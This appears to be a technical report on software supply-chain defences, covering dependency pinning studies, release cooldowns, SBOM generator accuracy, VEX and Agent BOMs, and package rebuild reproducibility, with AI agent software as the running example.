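A waiting period, or cooldown, leaves versions unpinned but makes the resolver ignore any release younger than a set age, such as seven days. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), some tools also accept a fixed cutoff date. A seven-day cutoff moves forward every day, while a cutoff of 1 November 2026 permanently excludes later releases, including security fixes.

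### Direct pins in npm

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) measured the effects of pinning direct dependencies in npm projects. They randomly sampled 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories. For each project, they copied the dependency file and, in the copy, pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version its constraint allowed.

They then had npm resolve both copies as it would have done on five dates, 90 days apart, between September 2022 and September 2023. Nobody updated the pins during the simulated year. The averages below cover all five dates:

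| Average per project | Original constraints | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies anywhere in the graph | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Pinning removed only about 1% of the floating dependencies, because most were outside the developer's control. The median GitHub repository had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. The number of vulnerable dependencies also rose by about a quarter. A team that updates its pins regularly would do better, but this would take more work.

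These averages hide a difference between small and large projects. To find it, the researchers used a panel regression, a statistical model that compares the same projects over time and allows for lasting differences between them:

```
ln(M + 1)  =  a × pinning  +  b × ln(size)  +  c × pinning × ln(size)
              +  project effect  +  date effect
```

M is the measured quantity, such as the number of floating dependencies. `pinning` is 1 for the pinned copy and 0 for the original, and `size` is the number of packages in the graph. For floating dependencies, a was −0.519 and c was 0.084, so pinning changes the left-hand side by −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(size).

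By this calculation, pinning leads to about 17% fewer floating dependencies in a graph of 50 packages and 9% fewer in a graph of 150, but about 6% more in a graph of 1,000. The effect changes direction at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub repositories had graphs at least that large.

### How a pin can add floating dependencies

The increase comes from the way npm handles duplicates. Suppose a JavaScript application uses S and a tool library, which also uses S:

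1. The application accepts `^1.4.0` of S and the tool library accepts `^1.5.0`. Version 1.6.0 satisfies both, so npm installs one copy.
2. S 1.6.0 has floating dependencies on two more packages, T and U. The graph has five floating arrows: from the application to S and to the tool library, from the tool library to S, and from S to T and U.
3. The developer pins the tool library and pins S to 1.4.0. No single version of S now suits both the application and the tool library.
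4. npm installs S 1.4.0 for the application and S 1.6.0 for the tool library.
5. The older S needs T, U and a third package, V, and accepts a range of versions for each.

The pins removed two floating arrows and the second copy of S added three, so the total rose from five to six. An attacker can now also get in through V, which the application didn't use before. Pinning usually removes more arrows than it adds in a small graph, but in a large one the developer controls only a tiny share of the arrows, and there are many more packages that npm might have to duplicate.

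But the count probably overstates the extra danger. After step 5, two floating arrows lead to T, but an attacker who took over T could already have reached the application through the first. He and colleagues also treat every floating dependency as equally likely to be attacked. Their result is strong evidence that direct pins do little to protect a large npm project, but weaker evidence that the pins make an attack more likely.

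### Pinning in a hundred chosen packages

The researchers also asked whether a few maintainers could protect everyone else. They built a graph of 1,566,434 npm packages and assumed that an attacker would take over one of the 1,000 with the greatest impact. They defined impact as the share of all npm downloads that go to packages the attack can reach:

```
impact(a)  =  downloads of all packages that a malicious release of a can reach
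              -----------------------------------------------------------------
                              downloads of all npm packages
```

With no defence, the average attack reached 1.93% of downloads. The researchers then pinned the dependencies of up to 100 packages. This worked best for packages with both many downloads and high betweenness.

| Packages that pin | Reduction if they pin only direct dependencies | Reduction if they can pass all their pins downstream |
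|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.21% | 51.34% |
| 100 | 30.09% | 75.81% |

Passing pins downstream works better because a package can then block every path that runs through it. If the framework uses S through a document reader and pins only the reader, the reader's floating constraint can still let in a malicious version of S. If the framework could also pass on its choice of S, its dependents would be safe on that path. npm doesn't allow this because it ignores the `package-lock.json` of any package installed as a dependency.

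The simulation assumes that the chosen maintainers review every update at once and recognize every attack. It also assumes that malicious releases stay available for a long time, and the paper cites an earlier study's average of 209 days. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for only hours, which leaves much less harm for coordinated pinning to prevent.

### Whether this applies to Python agents

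A Python environment can't hold two versions of S, so pip can't create the duplicates that caused the increase in npm. Given the constraints in step 3, pip would report a conflict and install nothing. He and colleagues expect direct pins in such systems to help slightly instead of doing harm, but to cause more conflicts. They left measuring this to future research.

A direct pin can also cover more in Python than in npm. If the shop pins LiteLLM to one version, every other package in that Python environment has to use that version. In npm, the pin would control only the application's own copy, and another dependency could bring in a newer one. Python developers can therefore pin a transitive dependency, provided they know they have it. A shop that had pinned CrewAI but not LiteLLM could still have received the March malware if CrewAI's constraint allowed the infected version.

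The study's findings apply more directly to agents with JavaScript parts. LangChain's JavaScript edition and many MCP servers install their dependencies from npm, where a large dependency graph can contain the duplicates that He and colleagues found.

The proposal to pass pins downstream would probably work badly in Python. Most of the agent frameworks in *ADK Arena* require `pydantic`. If each framework passed on an exact `pydantic` pin, a developer could combine two frameworks only if their maintainers happened to choose the same version.

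### The case for complete lock files

The title *Pinning Is Futile* refers to pins on direct dependencies. For finished applications, the paper recommends a lock file that every developer and build machine shares. In its sample, 44% of GitHub repositories had one. A lock file would have protected a Python application from all three 2026 attacks if it was created before the attacks and not updated during them.

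The drawback is that someone has to decide when to update hundreds of packages, most of which the team didn't choose. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) uses the term "stale pin" for a release that still pins an old version of a dependency after a newer one is out. Many skills on ClawHub also pin old versions of their dependencies, and these often have known flaws.

Skills can also have the opposite problem. A Python script can list the packages it needs in a comment at the top, and the command `uv run` installs them when the script starts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company SafeDep used this in January 2026 to demonstrate an attack on skills:

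1. The author publishes a skill whose script names a package without a version. The package is harmless or doesn't exist yet.
2. A reviewer finds nothing wrong and approves the skill.
3. The attacker publishes a malicious version of the package.
4. The next time an agent runs the script, uv installs that version. The skill's own files haven't changed.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends pins and lock files, which would take a skill's author almost no effort. A lock file is better because a pin in the script covers only the packages listed there. But the registry or the user would have to require it, since the skill's author may be the attacker.

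### What a seven-day wait saves and costs

A lock file needs updating at some point, and a waiting period makes it less likely that the update will bring in malware. The main evidence comes from past attacks. William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a wait could have blocked most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs estimates that a one-day wait would have stopped the spread of malicious versions of Axios, a popular npm package, in March 2026.

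These samples are small and include only attacks that somebody noticed. A wait also delays the fix for an accidental flaw, so its value depends on which event is more likely. For the shop, suppose that:

- a successful attack costs $100,000, whether it comes through malware or an accidental flaw;
- a malicious version of S stays online for 2.4 hours, about as long as LiteLLM's did in March;
- an urgent fix comes out on the day its flaw becomes public, the flaw is reachable through the shop's email, and each day without the fix brings a 1% chance of an attack.

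A seven-day wait then adds about 7 × 1% × $100,000 = $7,000 to the expected cost of each urgent flaw. The amount it saves depends on how often the shop resolves its dependencies afresh:

| Fresh resolution | Chance of getting the malware without a wait | Expected saving per malicious release | Expected cost per urgent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 100% | $100,000 | $7,000 |
| Every day | 10% | $10,000 | $7,000 |
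| Every 30 days, with a lock file in between | 0.33% | $333 | $7,000 |

In the last row, the waiting period still delays fixes by an average of seven days, because a fix that is less than a week old at one monthly update has to wait for the next. This happens to 7 fixes in 30 and delays each by 30 days.

If the shop resolves its dependencies daily, waiting prevents at least as much harm as it causes when there are at least seven malicious releases for every ten urgent fixes. For a build system that resolves them hourly, the threshold is only seven for every hundred. With monthly updates, it rises to 21 malicious releases for each urgent fix, because the lock file already prevents most of the harm from malicious releases.

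The actual cost may be much lower. The 1% is a guess, and at 0.1% each urgent fix would cost $700. The calculation also covers only flaws that an attacker can reach, which are a small share of those that scanners report. Many fixes come out well before the advisory, so a seven-day wait is often over by the time the flaw becomes public.

*dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues against waiting. It calculates a break-even ratio from a more detailed model that includes how long people take to detect attacks, and it comes with a script for readers who want to change the assumptions.

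Most releases that a waiting period holds back are harmless. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company proxy that blocks npm and PyPI releases for seven days. The proxy refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and all those Jurković examined were normal releases. These delays are a modest inconvenience if developers can get urgent fixes another way.

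### Exceptions for security fixes

If security fixes can skip the wait, most of the drawback in the last column of the table disappears. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing ordinary updates, but it still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). When it proposes a security update for a project that uses pnpm or recent versions of Yarn, it also switches off any waiting period in the project's own settings, which could otherwise block the fix.

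Other tools rely more on the developer to set exceptions. npm and pnpm have lists of exempt packages, and uv lets the developer set a different limit for each package. If a whole package stays exempt, any later malicious release of it will also skip the wait. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has an experimental feature that avoids this by letting a developer approve one exact version and recording it in the lock file.

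An attacker could also abuse the exception for security updates. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) points out that someone who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then obtain a CVE for the previous one, so that the malware looks like an urgent fix. Getting a false advisory accepted would take extra work and might draw attention to the malicious release, but the risk is still a good reason to have a person check security updates before accepting them.

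Waiting periods can also fail because of simple mistakes. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions an attack on the Nx project in which an old version of pnpm ignored the waiting-period setting without warning. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error if they don't recognize a setting. A project's settings also don't cover a developer who runs `pip install litellm` in another folder. A company proxy like Jurković's does cover that install, as long as the developer's machine can't bypass it.

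### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting works only because other people install new releases first and are harmed by the malicious ones. If everyone waited seven days, attacks might go unnoticed for seven days longer.

According to LWN, a technology news site, Woodruff replied that security companies, maintainers and registries have strong reasons to find attacks before users do. Automated scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, whether or not anyone installs it.

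The LiteLLM attacks partly support each side. A waiting period would have stopped the FutureSearch machine that crashed in March from installing the malware, but in October LiteLLM's own staff noticed the malicious release.

Many people still install new releases immediately. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a waiting period, most often seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could find one. Dependabot's new default has since made waiting much more common, but it delays only Dependabot's own proposals, so a program that accepts the newest versions and reinstalls its dependencies every day still gets new releases at once.

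If waiting becomes normal, attackers may adapt by writing malware that does nothing for the first few weeks. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor. *on dependency cooldowns* therefore argues for limiting what packages can do, such as preventing a build tool from reading passwords or contacting the internet. npm 12 introduced one such limit in July 2026, when it stopped running packages' installation scripts unless the developer approves them. A similar rule for pip would not have stopped the `.pth` files in the LiteLLM attacks, because those files run when Python starts.

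*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes moving the waiting period to the registry. Each new release would enter a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it for a few days before anyone else could install it. The Debian project already holds new package versions for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. The registry could also notify all of a package's maintainers when a release enters the queue, so Microsoft might have learned of the unauthorized `agent-framework` release before any user received it.

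A queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, including a developer who runs `pip install litellm` in the wrong folder. But it would delay urgent fixes for everyone, so the registry would need staff to review them quickly at any hour. The essay suggests paying for this by charging companies for faster reviews of their ordinary releases.

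## What an SBOM can and cannot show

When an advisory for S comes out, the shop must first find out which of its programs contain S. Its developers never chose S, so they may not recognize the name. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, lets them search files instead of asking every team.

### An SBOM for the example graph

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP or SPDX from the Linux Foundation. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, describe the two as equivalent for security work, though they use different terms. A shortened CycloneDX file for the shop's support agent could look like this:

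```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": { "component":
    { "type": "application", "name": "support-agent", "bom-ref": "app" } },
  "components": [
    { "type": "library", "name": "framework", "version": "3.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/framework@3.1", "bom-ref": "framework" },
    { "type": "library", "name": "s", "version": "1.4",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/s@1.4", "bom-ref": "s" }
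    (the gateway and the tool library have similar entries)
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "app", "dependsOn": ["framework", "gateway", "tool-library"] },
    { "ref": "framework", "dependsOn": ["s"] },
    { "ref": "gateway", "dependsOn": ["s"] },
    { "ref": "tool-library", "dependsOn": ["s"] }
  ]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, gives the registry, name and version of a component. The last part of the file records the arrows of the dependency graph. If the shop keeps one such file for each program, a single command can search them all:

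```
jq -r '.components[] | select(.name == "s")
       | input_filename + " " + .version' *.json
```

The command prints `support-agent.json 1.4`. The advisory covers versions below 1.5, so the support agent is exposed. (A script shouldn't compare version numbers as ordinary text, because "1.10" would then come before "1.5".) Following the arrows backwards from S shows that the framework, the gateway and the tool library all use it. But the file doesn't record version constraints, so it doesn't show the shop that the tool library's pin is keeping S at 1.4.

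### Where the list comes from

People rarely write an SBOM by hand. A program called a generator makes it from one of four kinds of input:

| Input | What the generator can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source files, such as `requirements.txt` | Direct dependencies and the versions they allow | Few transitive dependencies, and often no exact versions |
| Lock file | The exact version of every package in the graph | May differ from what is actually installed |
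| Installed environment | The packages on one machine | Includes packages the program never uses |
| Finished program or container image | Package records and traces left in files | Easily misses software that someone installed by hand |

An SBOM's completeness can depend more on the input file than on the generator. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two popular generators, Syft and Trivy, on the requirements file of Gym, a reinforcement learning library. Of the 15 dependencies listed in the file, both generators found only the five pinned to an exact version and skipped those with a version range. When the researchers made a lock file from the same requirements, both found the same 32 packages.

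Zhou and colleagues then tested SBOM generators on lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects in a collection of 2,414 repositories. Syft and Trivy produced identical lists that matched the lock files completely. Because the lists were checked against the same lock files, this shows that the generators read the files correctly, but not that the files matched what the programs ran.

Many Python projects have no lock file. Zhou and colleagues tried to create lock files automatically for 220 projects that had only a project file, using the Python package manager Poetry, and succeeded for 42. Other tools might have succeeded more often. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that 74.4% of the dependencies detected in its test data had no explicit version.

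Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, measured how much this affects the results. For 200 Python repositories, they compared four generators' lists with the packages pip actually installed:

| Generator | Listed packages that pip had installed | Installed packages that were on the list | Correct version, when the package was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
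| GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 21.6% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 31.0% |

Even the best generator missed a third of the installed packages. The version scores are a little unfair, though, because the researchers counted a version range as wrong even when the developer's file contained only a range, so the generator had no exact version to read.

SBOM generators disagree in a different way on JavaScript lock files. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects. On average, Syft listed 44% of the packages in the lock files, Trivy 33%, and cdxgen, from the CycloneDX project, 99%.

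Most of the difference comes from development dependencies, such as testing tools, which the finished program doesn't need. In one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. In projects that use the package managers Yarn or pnpm, it listed both kinds. Trivy tries to leave out development packages, but in Yarn projects it sometimes lists the packages that those development packages depend on.

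The shop can reasonably leave out development packages if it only wants to know what its finished agent runs, but it should include them if it wants to know what could steal keys from its build system. Prado and colleagues argue that lists with and without these packages are both useful. They suggest that SBOMs record each component's scope, such as production or development, in a standard field so that users can filter the list themselves.

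Zhou and colleagues' results seem to conflict with these, but they left JavaScript out because Syft and Trivy returned empty lists for npm's lock files. The two studies do disagree about Rust, where Trivy found every package in one study and 84% of them in the other. A lock file greatly improves an SBOM but doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

Without a lock file, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs for the JavaScript and Rust projects. A reader could mistake an empty SBOM for evidence that the program has no dependencies. For JavaScript, cdxgen instead tries to install the dependencies and lists what was installed. This gives a much better SBOM, but it installs the newest allowed versions, so generating the SBOM could itself download a malicious release.

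### Matching components to advisories

A scanner looks up each SBOM component in databases of known vulnerabilities. Most scanners search by purl, which a generator can build automatically for any package in a registry. The US National Vulnerability Database uses an older identifier, CPE, made up of a vendor, a product and a version. CPE also covers software from outside registries and hardware, but people choose the official names by hand, so a generator may guess the wrong name.

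A vulnerability lookup can return too many results when the package's version is missing. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up `setuptools`, a Python packaging tool, in the OSV database. OSV returned two vulnerabilities when the purl included version 77.0.3. Without a version, it returned all six recorded for the package.

A missing version in an SBOM can produce too many alerts in one scanner and none in another. Rosso and colleagues gave seven scanners an SBOM in which the purl of a vulnerable component had no version. Three reported the vulnerability, and two more did so once the researchers had filled in a separate version field. The other two, Dependency-Track and snyk-cli, reported nothing and gave no warning.

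That was one of 16 test SBOMs, and silent failures were common in the others too. Five of the seven scanners gave no useful warning when they failed to check a component that had only a CPE identifier. One of them, FOSSA, still displayed the component and its CPE, so a user could easily assume it had been checked. Some developers fixed problems in their scanners after the researchers contacted them, so individual results may be out of date. But a scan with no alerts is still weak evidence of safety unless the scanner also lists what it could not check.

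Differences in generators, matching rules and databases combine to make tools' results vary widely. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools examined the same application and reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies.

The databases may also cover agents poorly. *When Agents Fail*, a study of bugs in agents, warns that OSV-Scanner, which searches the OSV database, often misses risks specific to agent libraries such as LangChain. This is the researchers' judgement, and they did not measure how often it happens. They suggest adding known problems from developer forums, which would cover more faults but also mix ordinary bugs with security flaws.

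### False alarms

Even with a correct SBOM and a correct match, most alerts can be irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues examined 113 alerts in 16 repositories by hand and confirmed only nine; the other 92% were false alarms. One Ruby project had ten alerts for `activesupport`, a large library of general functions, but it never loaded the vulnerable parts, which handled web requests.

The researchers then checked whether each project used the vulnerable functions. This reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. The 92% may not apply to large programs or to agents, because the sample is small, contains no JavaScript, and consists mostly of repositories with a typical number of alerts for their language. But it agrees with the earlier findings for Java, bundled libraries and skills, where most dependents never reach the vulnerable code.

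A supplier that has investigated an alert can publish the result as a VEX statement, which records whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. The maker of the shop's gateway uses S only to write its own logs, so it could publish this in CycloneDX:

```
"vulnerabilities": [ {
  "id": "(the CVE number)",
  "analysis": { "state": "not_affected",
                "justification": "code_not_reachable" },
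  "affects": [ { "ref": "s" } ]
} ]
```

The statement is true of the gateway, but the shop can't use it to close the alert for its whole agent, because the tool library uses the same copy of S to process files from strangers. The shop needs a separate answer for that use.

VEX is only a format for recording a conclusion, so somebody still has to investigate. The shop's scanner also has to read the VEX statement. In tests by Rosso and colleagues, only Dependency-Track used a VEX statement inside an SBOM to suppress an alert, and a user had to start that step manually.

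### AI agents as investigators

Language models could do much of this work. *VEX-Bench* tests them on 75 real cases from Python, Java and Go projects. Each agent gets a project's source code and a CVE number for one of its dependencies. It must identify the flaw, decide whether the flaw affects the project, and explain why if it doesn't. Security experts had already judged the project affected in 22 cases and unaffected in 53.

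The results become easier to compare when converted into numbers of cases (the agents' figures are rounded averages of three runs):

| Method | Affected projects found, out of 22 | False alarms, out of 53 | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | 17 | 45 | Not measured |
| Trivy | 13 | 37 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 6 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 2 | $1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 5 | $0.08 |

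The agents removed most of the false alarms at a low price, given that an expert needed about half an hour per case. GPT-5.5 made the fewest mistakes overall but missed six affected projects, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about three. A missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, because a wrong "not affected" verdict closes the alert and nobody looks again. A team could let an agent sort the alerts and have a person check any "not affected" verdict on a serious flaw.

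Agents were less reliable at giving the exact reason. GPT-5.5 scored 73.5% on a measure that weights each type of reason equally, and every other model scored below 65%. Some of these errors are debatable. The researchers reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 cited the project's configuration instead of unreachable code, and both explanations were valid in four of them.

The test has some limits for agent software. It has no npm cases, and the four agents compared by language did worst on Python. The cases also come from proposed code changes that mentioned a CVE, so maintainers had already thought each flaw worth attention. That may be why 29% of these projects were affected, compared with 8% of the alerts that Zhou and colleagues checked. Models released since the test may do better.

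Ordinary reachability analysis helped much less than the agents did. In the 30 Go cases, it reduced OSV-Scanner's alerts from 29 to 21, but it also removed the alert for one of the seven affected projects. Zhou and colleagues had reported a much larger reduction in Go, from 121 alerts to 31, but they had no expert verdicts to check whether every removal was right.

### What an AI BOM adds

An AI BOM extends the list to models and data. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, which can include a model card describing the model's purpose, training and limits. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI systems and datasets. CycloneDX can also record a component's ancestors, so a search for a flagged Hugging Face model would also find its fine-tuned derivatives if their developers had filled in that field.

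Models and datasets are still only part of an agent. Wang and colleagues argue that the inventory should also include its tools, MCP servers, skills, memory and approval rules, and how these are connected. They call this an Agent BOM, and their tool AgentFlow builds one from a program's source code:

1. It looks for the constructs that agent frameworks use, such as the line that creates an agent or marks a function as a tool. It knows 143 of these constructs across five frameworks.
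2. It traces each name back to its definition, so that `send_email` in an agent's list of tools leads to the MCP server behind it.
3. It draws a graph of which parts belong to each agent, which agents and tools can start one another, and where information can flow.
4. It follows the first kind of link from each agent to list its model, prompts, tools and memory.

In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand its work to a second agent, which can send email after a person approves. An ordinary call graph would not show the handover, because the framework calls the second agent while the program runs, and no function in the program calls it directly.

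Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three AI BOM scanners on 100 agent programs:

| Tool | Total entries | Agents | Models | Tools, MCP servers and skills | Links between agents and their parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 784 | 260 | 565 | 926 |
| Trusera | 3,615 | None | 236 | None | None |
| Drako | 971 | 141 | 201 | 194 | None |
| Cisco | 141 | 17 | 90 | 4 | 20 |

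The table counts the items each tool found, not how many were correct, so it can't show that AgentFlow is more accurate. Trusera has the most entries because it lists many software packages and other general items. The comparison shows that the three existing scanners recorded almost nothing about how an agent's parts fit together, which is the information AgentFlow was designed to add.

AgentFlow handles only Python programs, and it can miss tools that a program adds while running. It also works at the level of agents and tools and doesn't look for flaws inside libraries. The shop would therefore need both the Agent BOM and the SBOM to trace an attack. The Agent BOM could show that the agent reading customers' email can call the file-processing tool, and the SBOM could show that this tool's library depends on S 1.4.

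### Blind spots

SBOM generators look mainly for package names, so they easily miss code that has no package entry of its own. A list of Python packages would include igraph but not the copy of libxml2 inside its wheel. It would also include SGLang but wouldn't show that some of its code came from vLLM.

The SBOM generator cdxgen tries to find copied libraries by their file names. If a JavaScript project contains a file whose name includes a library and a version, such as jQuery 3.2.1, cdxgen adds that library to the SBOM with a confidence score of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lock file. Prado and colleagues found 786 entries of this kind. The method sometimes produces nonsense, such as a package called `for` with the version `license`, and it couldn't find a few pasted functions like those in SGLang.

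SBOMs also often miss software that someone installed by hand. *Software Dark Matter* cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, 51% of which included at least one manually installed package. Popular SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. An agent's image may well contain such software if the developer added a command-line tool for the agent to use.

Model files are often missing from an SBOM because the program downloads them when it starts. An SBOM made from the source code would list `torch`, which loads the file, but not the file itself. An AI BOM could include the model's name and hash, but the entry stays accurate only if the program always loads that exact file. If the program downloads the newest version of a model, the model can change while the program and its SBOM stay the same.

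A remote MCP server is even harder to cover in an SBOM. CycloneDX can describe outside services, so the shop could list the address of the mail company's server, but only the mail company can list the packages the server uses. Even if the company shared an SBOM, it would be outdated as soon as the company updated its server. The shop would have to ask for a new SBOM with every release, or for a promise to report serious flaws.

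A list made when the developer built the agent also can't include what the agent or its skills install later. The shop could regularly list the installed packages again, but it might miss a temporary environment that a script creates and deletes within minutes. To record the packages in it, the shop would need to log each installation as it happens.

### What the law and official guidance require

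The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements sold in the EU, and its main obligations take effect in December 2027. Rosso and colleagues write that the act doesn't strictly mandate SBOMs, but Annex I lists drawing one up as one of a manufacturer's duties. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies.

*Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) follows the act's definition and tests generators only on directly integrated components. If the shop sold its support agent as a product, a list of the framework, the gateway and the tool library would meet the act's minimum even if it left out S. Most vulnerable dependencies in the earlier studies were transitive, so a manufacturer that wants to find such dependencies has to do more than the act requires.

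A US executive order of May 2021 brought SBOMs into federal software purchasing. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) then set seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, another unique identifier, its dependency relationships, the author of the SBOM, and the time the SBOM was created. None of these fields is specific to AI, so an SBOM could include all seven without naming the model an agent uses or the MCP servers it contacts.

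Common generators don't meet even this standard. Prado and colleagues found that Syft, Trivy and cdxgen all left the supplier field empty for every component. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that no GitHub SBOM met the full list, for the same reason. A company that has to comply would need to add supplier names from another source.

In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft update to the minimum elements for an SBOM for public comment. It adds each component's license and hash, the name of the tool that made the SBOM, and whether the tool ran before, during or after the build. The hash would let a user detect when two files with the same version number differ. Syft and Trivy recorded no component hashes in the tests by Prado and colleagues. Knowing when the tool ran would help a reader judge whether the SBOM lists the components a developer planned to use or those in the finished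 program.

### Using an SBOM in an incident

On 24 March 2026, a company with an SBOM for every build could have searched for the malicious LiteLLM versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and found the affected builds within minutes. A company that made its SBOMs from source files once a month probably could not have done this, because its latest SBOM might have listed LiteLLM without a version, or with the version from early March, even if a container built that day had installed a malicious one.

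Old SBOMs are worth keeping because they show what was installed in build environments that have since been deleted. If malware ran in one for ten minutes before the deletion, any keys it exposed would still work, and the company would need that record to decide which keys to replace. The SBOM would not have blocked the installation, and finding the affected builds doesn't remove the malware or recover the keys.

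For accidental flaws, we can estimate an SBOM's benefit from the earlier timeline in which S reached the shop through a document reader. The flaw was public for 110 days before the shop installed the fix, and the shop caused only the last ten days of that delay. An SBOM could shorten those ten days by speeding up the search, but it could not make the maintainers of S, the document reader or the tool library release their new versions sooner.

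The shop could still use the SBOM during the other 100 days. On the day of the advisory, it would learn that its support agent contained S 1.4 as a dependency of the document reader. It could then stop the agent from opening customers' attachments until the fix arrived.

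## Reproducible builds and provenance

An SBOM can show that a program contains `agent-framework` 1.26.1, but not whether that package was built from Microsoft's source code. The malicious code in that version was never in Microsoft's repository, so a developer could have read every line of the public source without finding it.

Two techniques are meant to connect a published file to its source. With a reproducible build, anyone can rebuild the file from its source and check that the result is identical. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced the file.

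### How to build the same file twice

Suppose the shop wants to check the wheel that its gateway's maintainer published:

1. Fix the source. The shop finds the exact commit (a saved state of the repository) that the maintainer used.
2. Fix the tools. It installs the same versions of the compiler, the packaging tool and everything else the build needs.
3. Fix the environment. It uses the same operating system, folder names and language settings. It also sets a build date, which many tools read from a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` instead of the computer's clock.
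4. Build the wheel on a machine that the maintainer doesn't control.
5. Compare the new wheel's hash with the published one's.

If the hashes match, an attacker could have hidden malware in the published wheel only by tampering with both builds in the same way. That could happen if both used the same compromised compiler, so the second builder should get its tools independently.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, investigated 134 packages that they couldn't reproduce exactly and identified 185 causes, including these:

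| Cause | Example | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Different versions of build tools or dependencies | `tidesurf` used version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different C code | 47 |
| The release process edited the source | An automated job wrote in a new version number | 38 |
| The release process created extra files | `lingui-swc` ran additional steps whose output went into the package | 28 |
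| Timestamps | The archive recorded the time of the build | 18 |
| Wrong commit | The rebuild started from a slightly different state of the source | 11 |
| Compiled code | The compiler produced different machine code | 5 |
| Unstable order | A tool listed the same items in a different order | 4 |

Many of these differences don't affect how the program runs. Some tools therefore normalize both files, which means removing differences they consider harmless, before comparing them:

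```
exact match:       wheel₁ = wheel₂
equivalent match:  norm(wheel₁) = norm(wheel₂)
```

Normalizing too much could hide an attack. A wheel's `METADATA` file, for example, lists the packages that pip must install with it, so a comparison that ignored the whole file could miss a malicious dependency. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) presents daleq4py, a tool that avoids this by comparing the dependency lists after removing differences such as capitalization and quotation marks.

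### How often rebuilds match

Published reproducibility rates range from 0% to 100%, largely because researchers test different things. *Towards Reproducibility for Software Packages in Scripting Language Ecosystems* (2025) cites an earlier study in which all the npm packages tested were reproducible, but only 12.2% of the Python packages and none of the Ruby ones were. The Python rate rose to 98% after the researchers changed pip to set file permissions consistently. The 2025 paper argues that such tests measure the standard build tool more than the individual packages.

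It is much harder to recreate a file that a maintainer has already published. Solarin and colleagues tried this with the latest versions of 34,005 packages from four registries, using only information available to the public. For packages without a provenance attestation, the results were:

| Registry | Rebuild finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Matched overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
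| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Files that differed only in harmless details count as matches, so the share of identical files is lower. The researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 15% to 42% of packages, depending on the registry. A better tool might rebuild more of the remaining packages.

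When Solarin and colleagues ran their own rebuild twice, they got identical files at least 93% of the time in every registry, so inconsistent tools are a fairly small part of the problem. The main difficulty is finding out which source, tool versions and extra steps the maintainer used. Rust does best partly because its packages normally include the commit they came from.

Dietrich and White studied popular PyPI releases with no compiled code. They used two rebuilding tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild:

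| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
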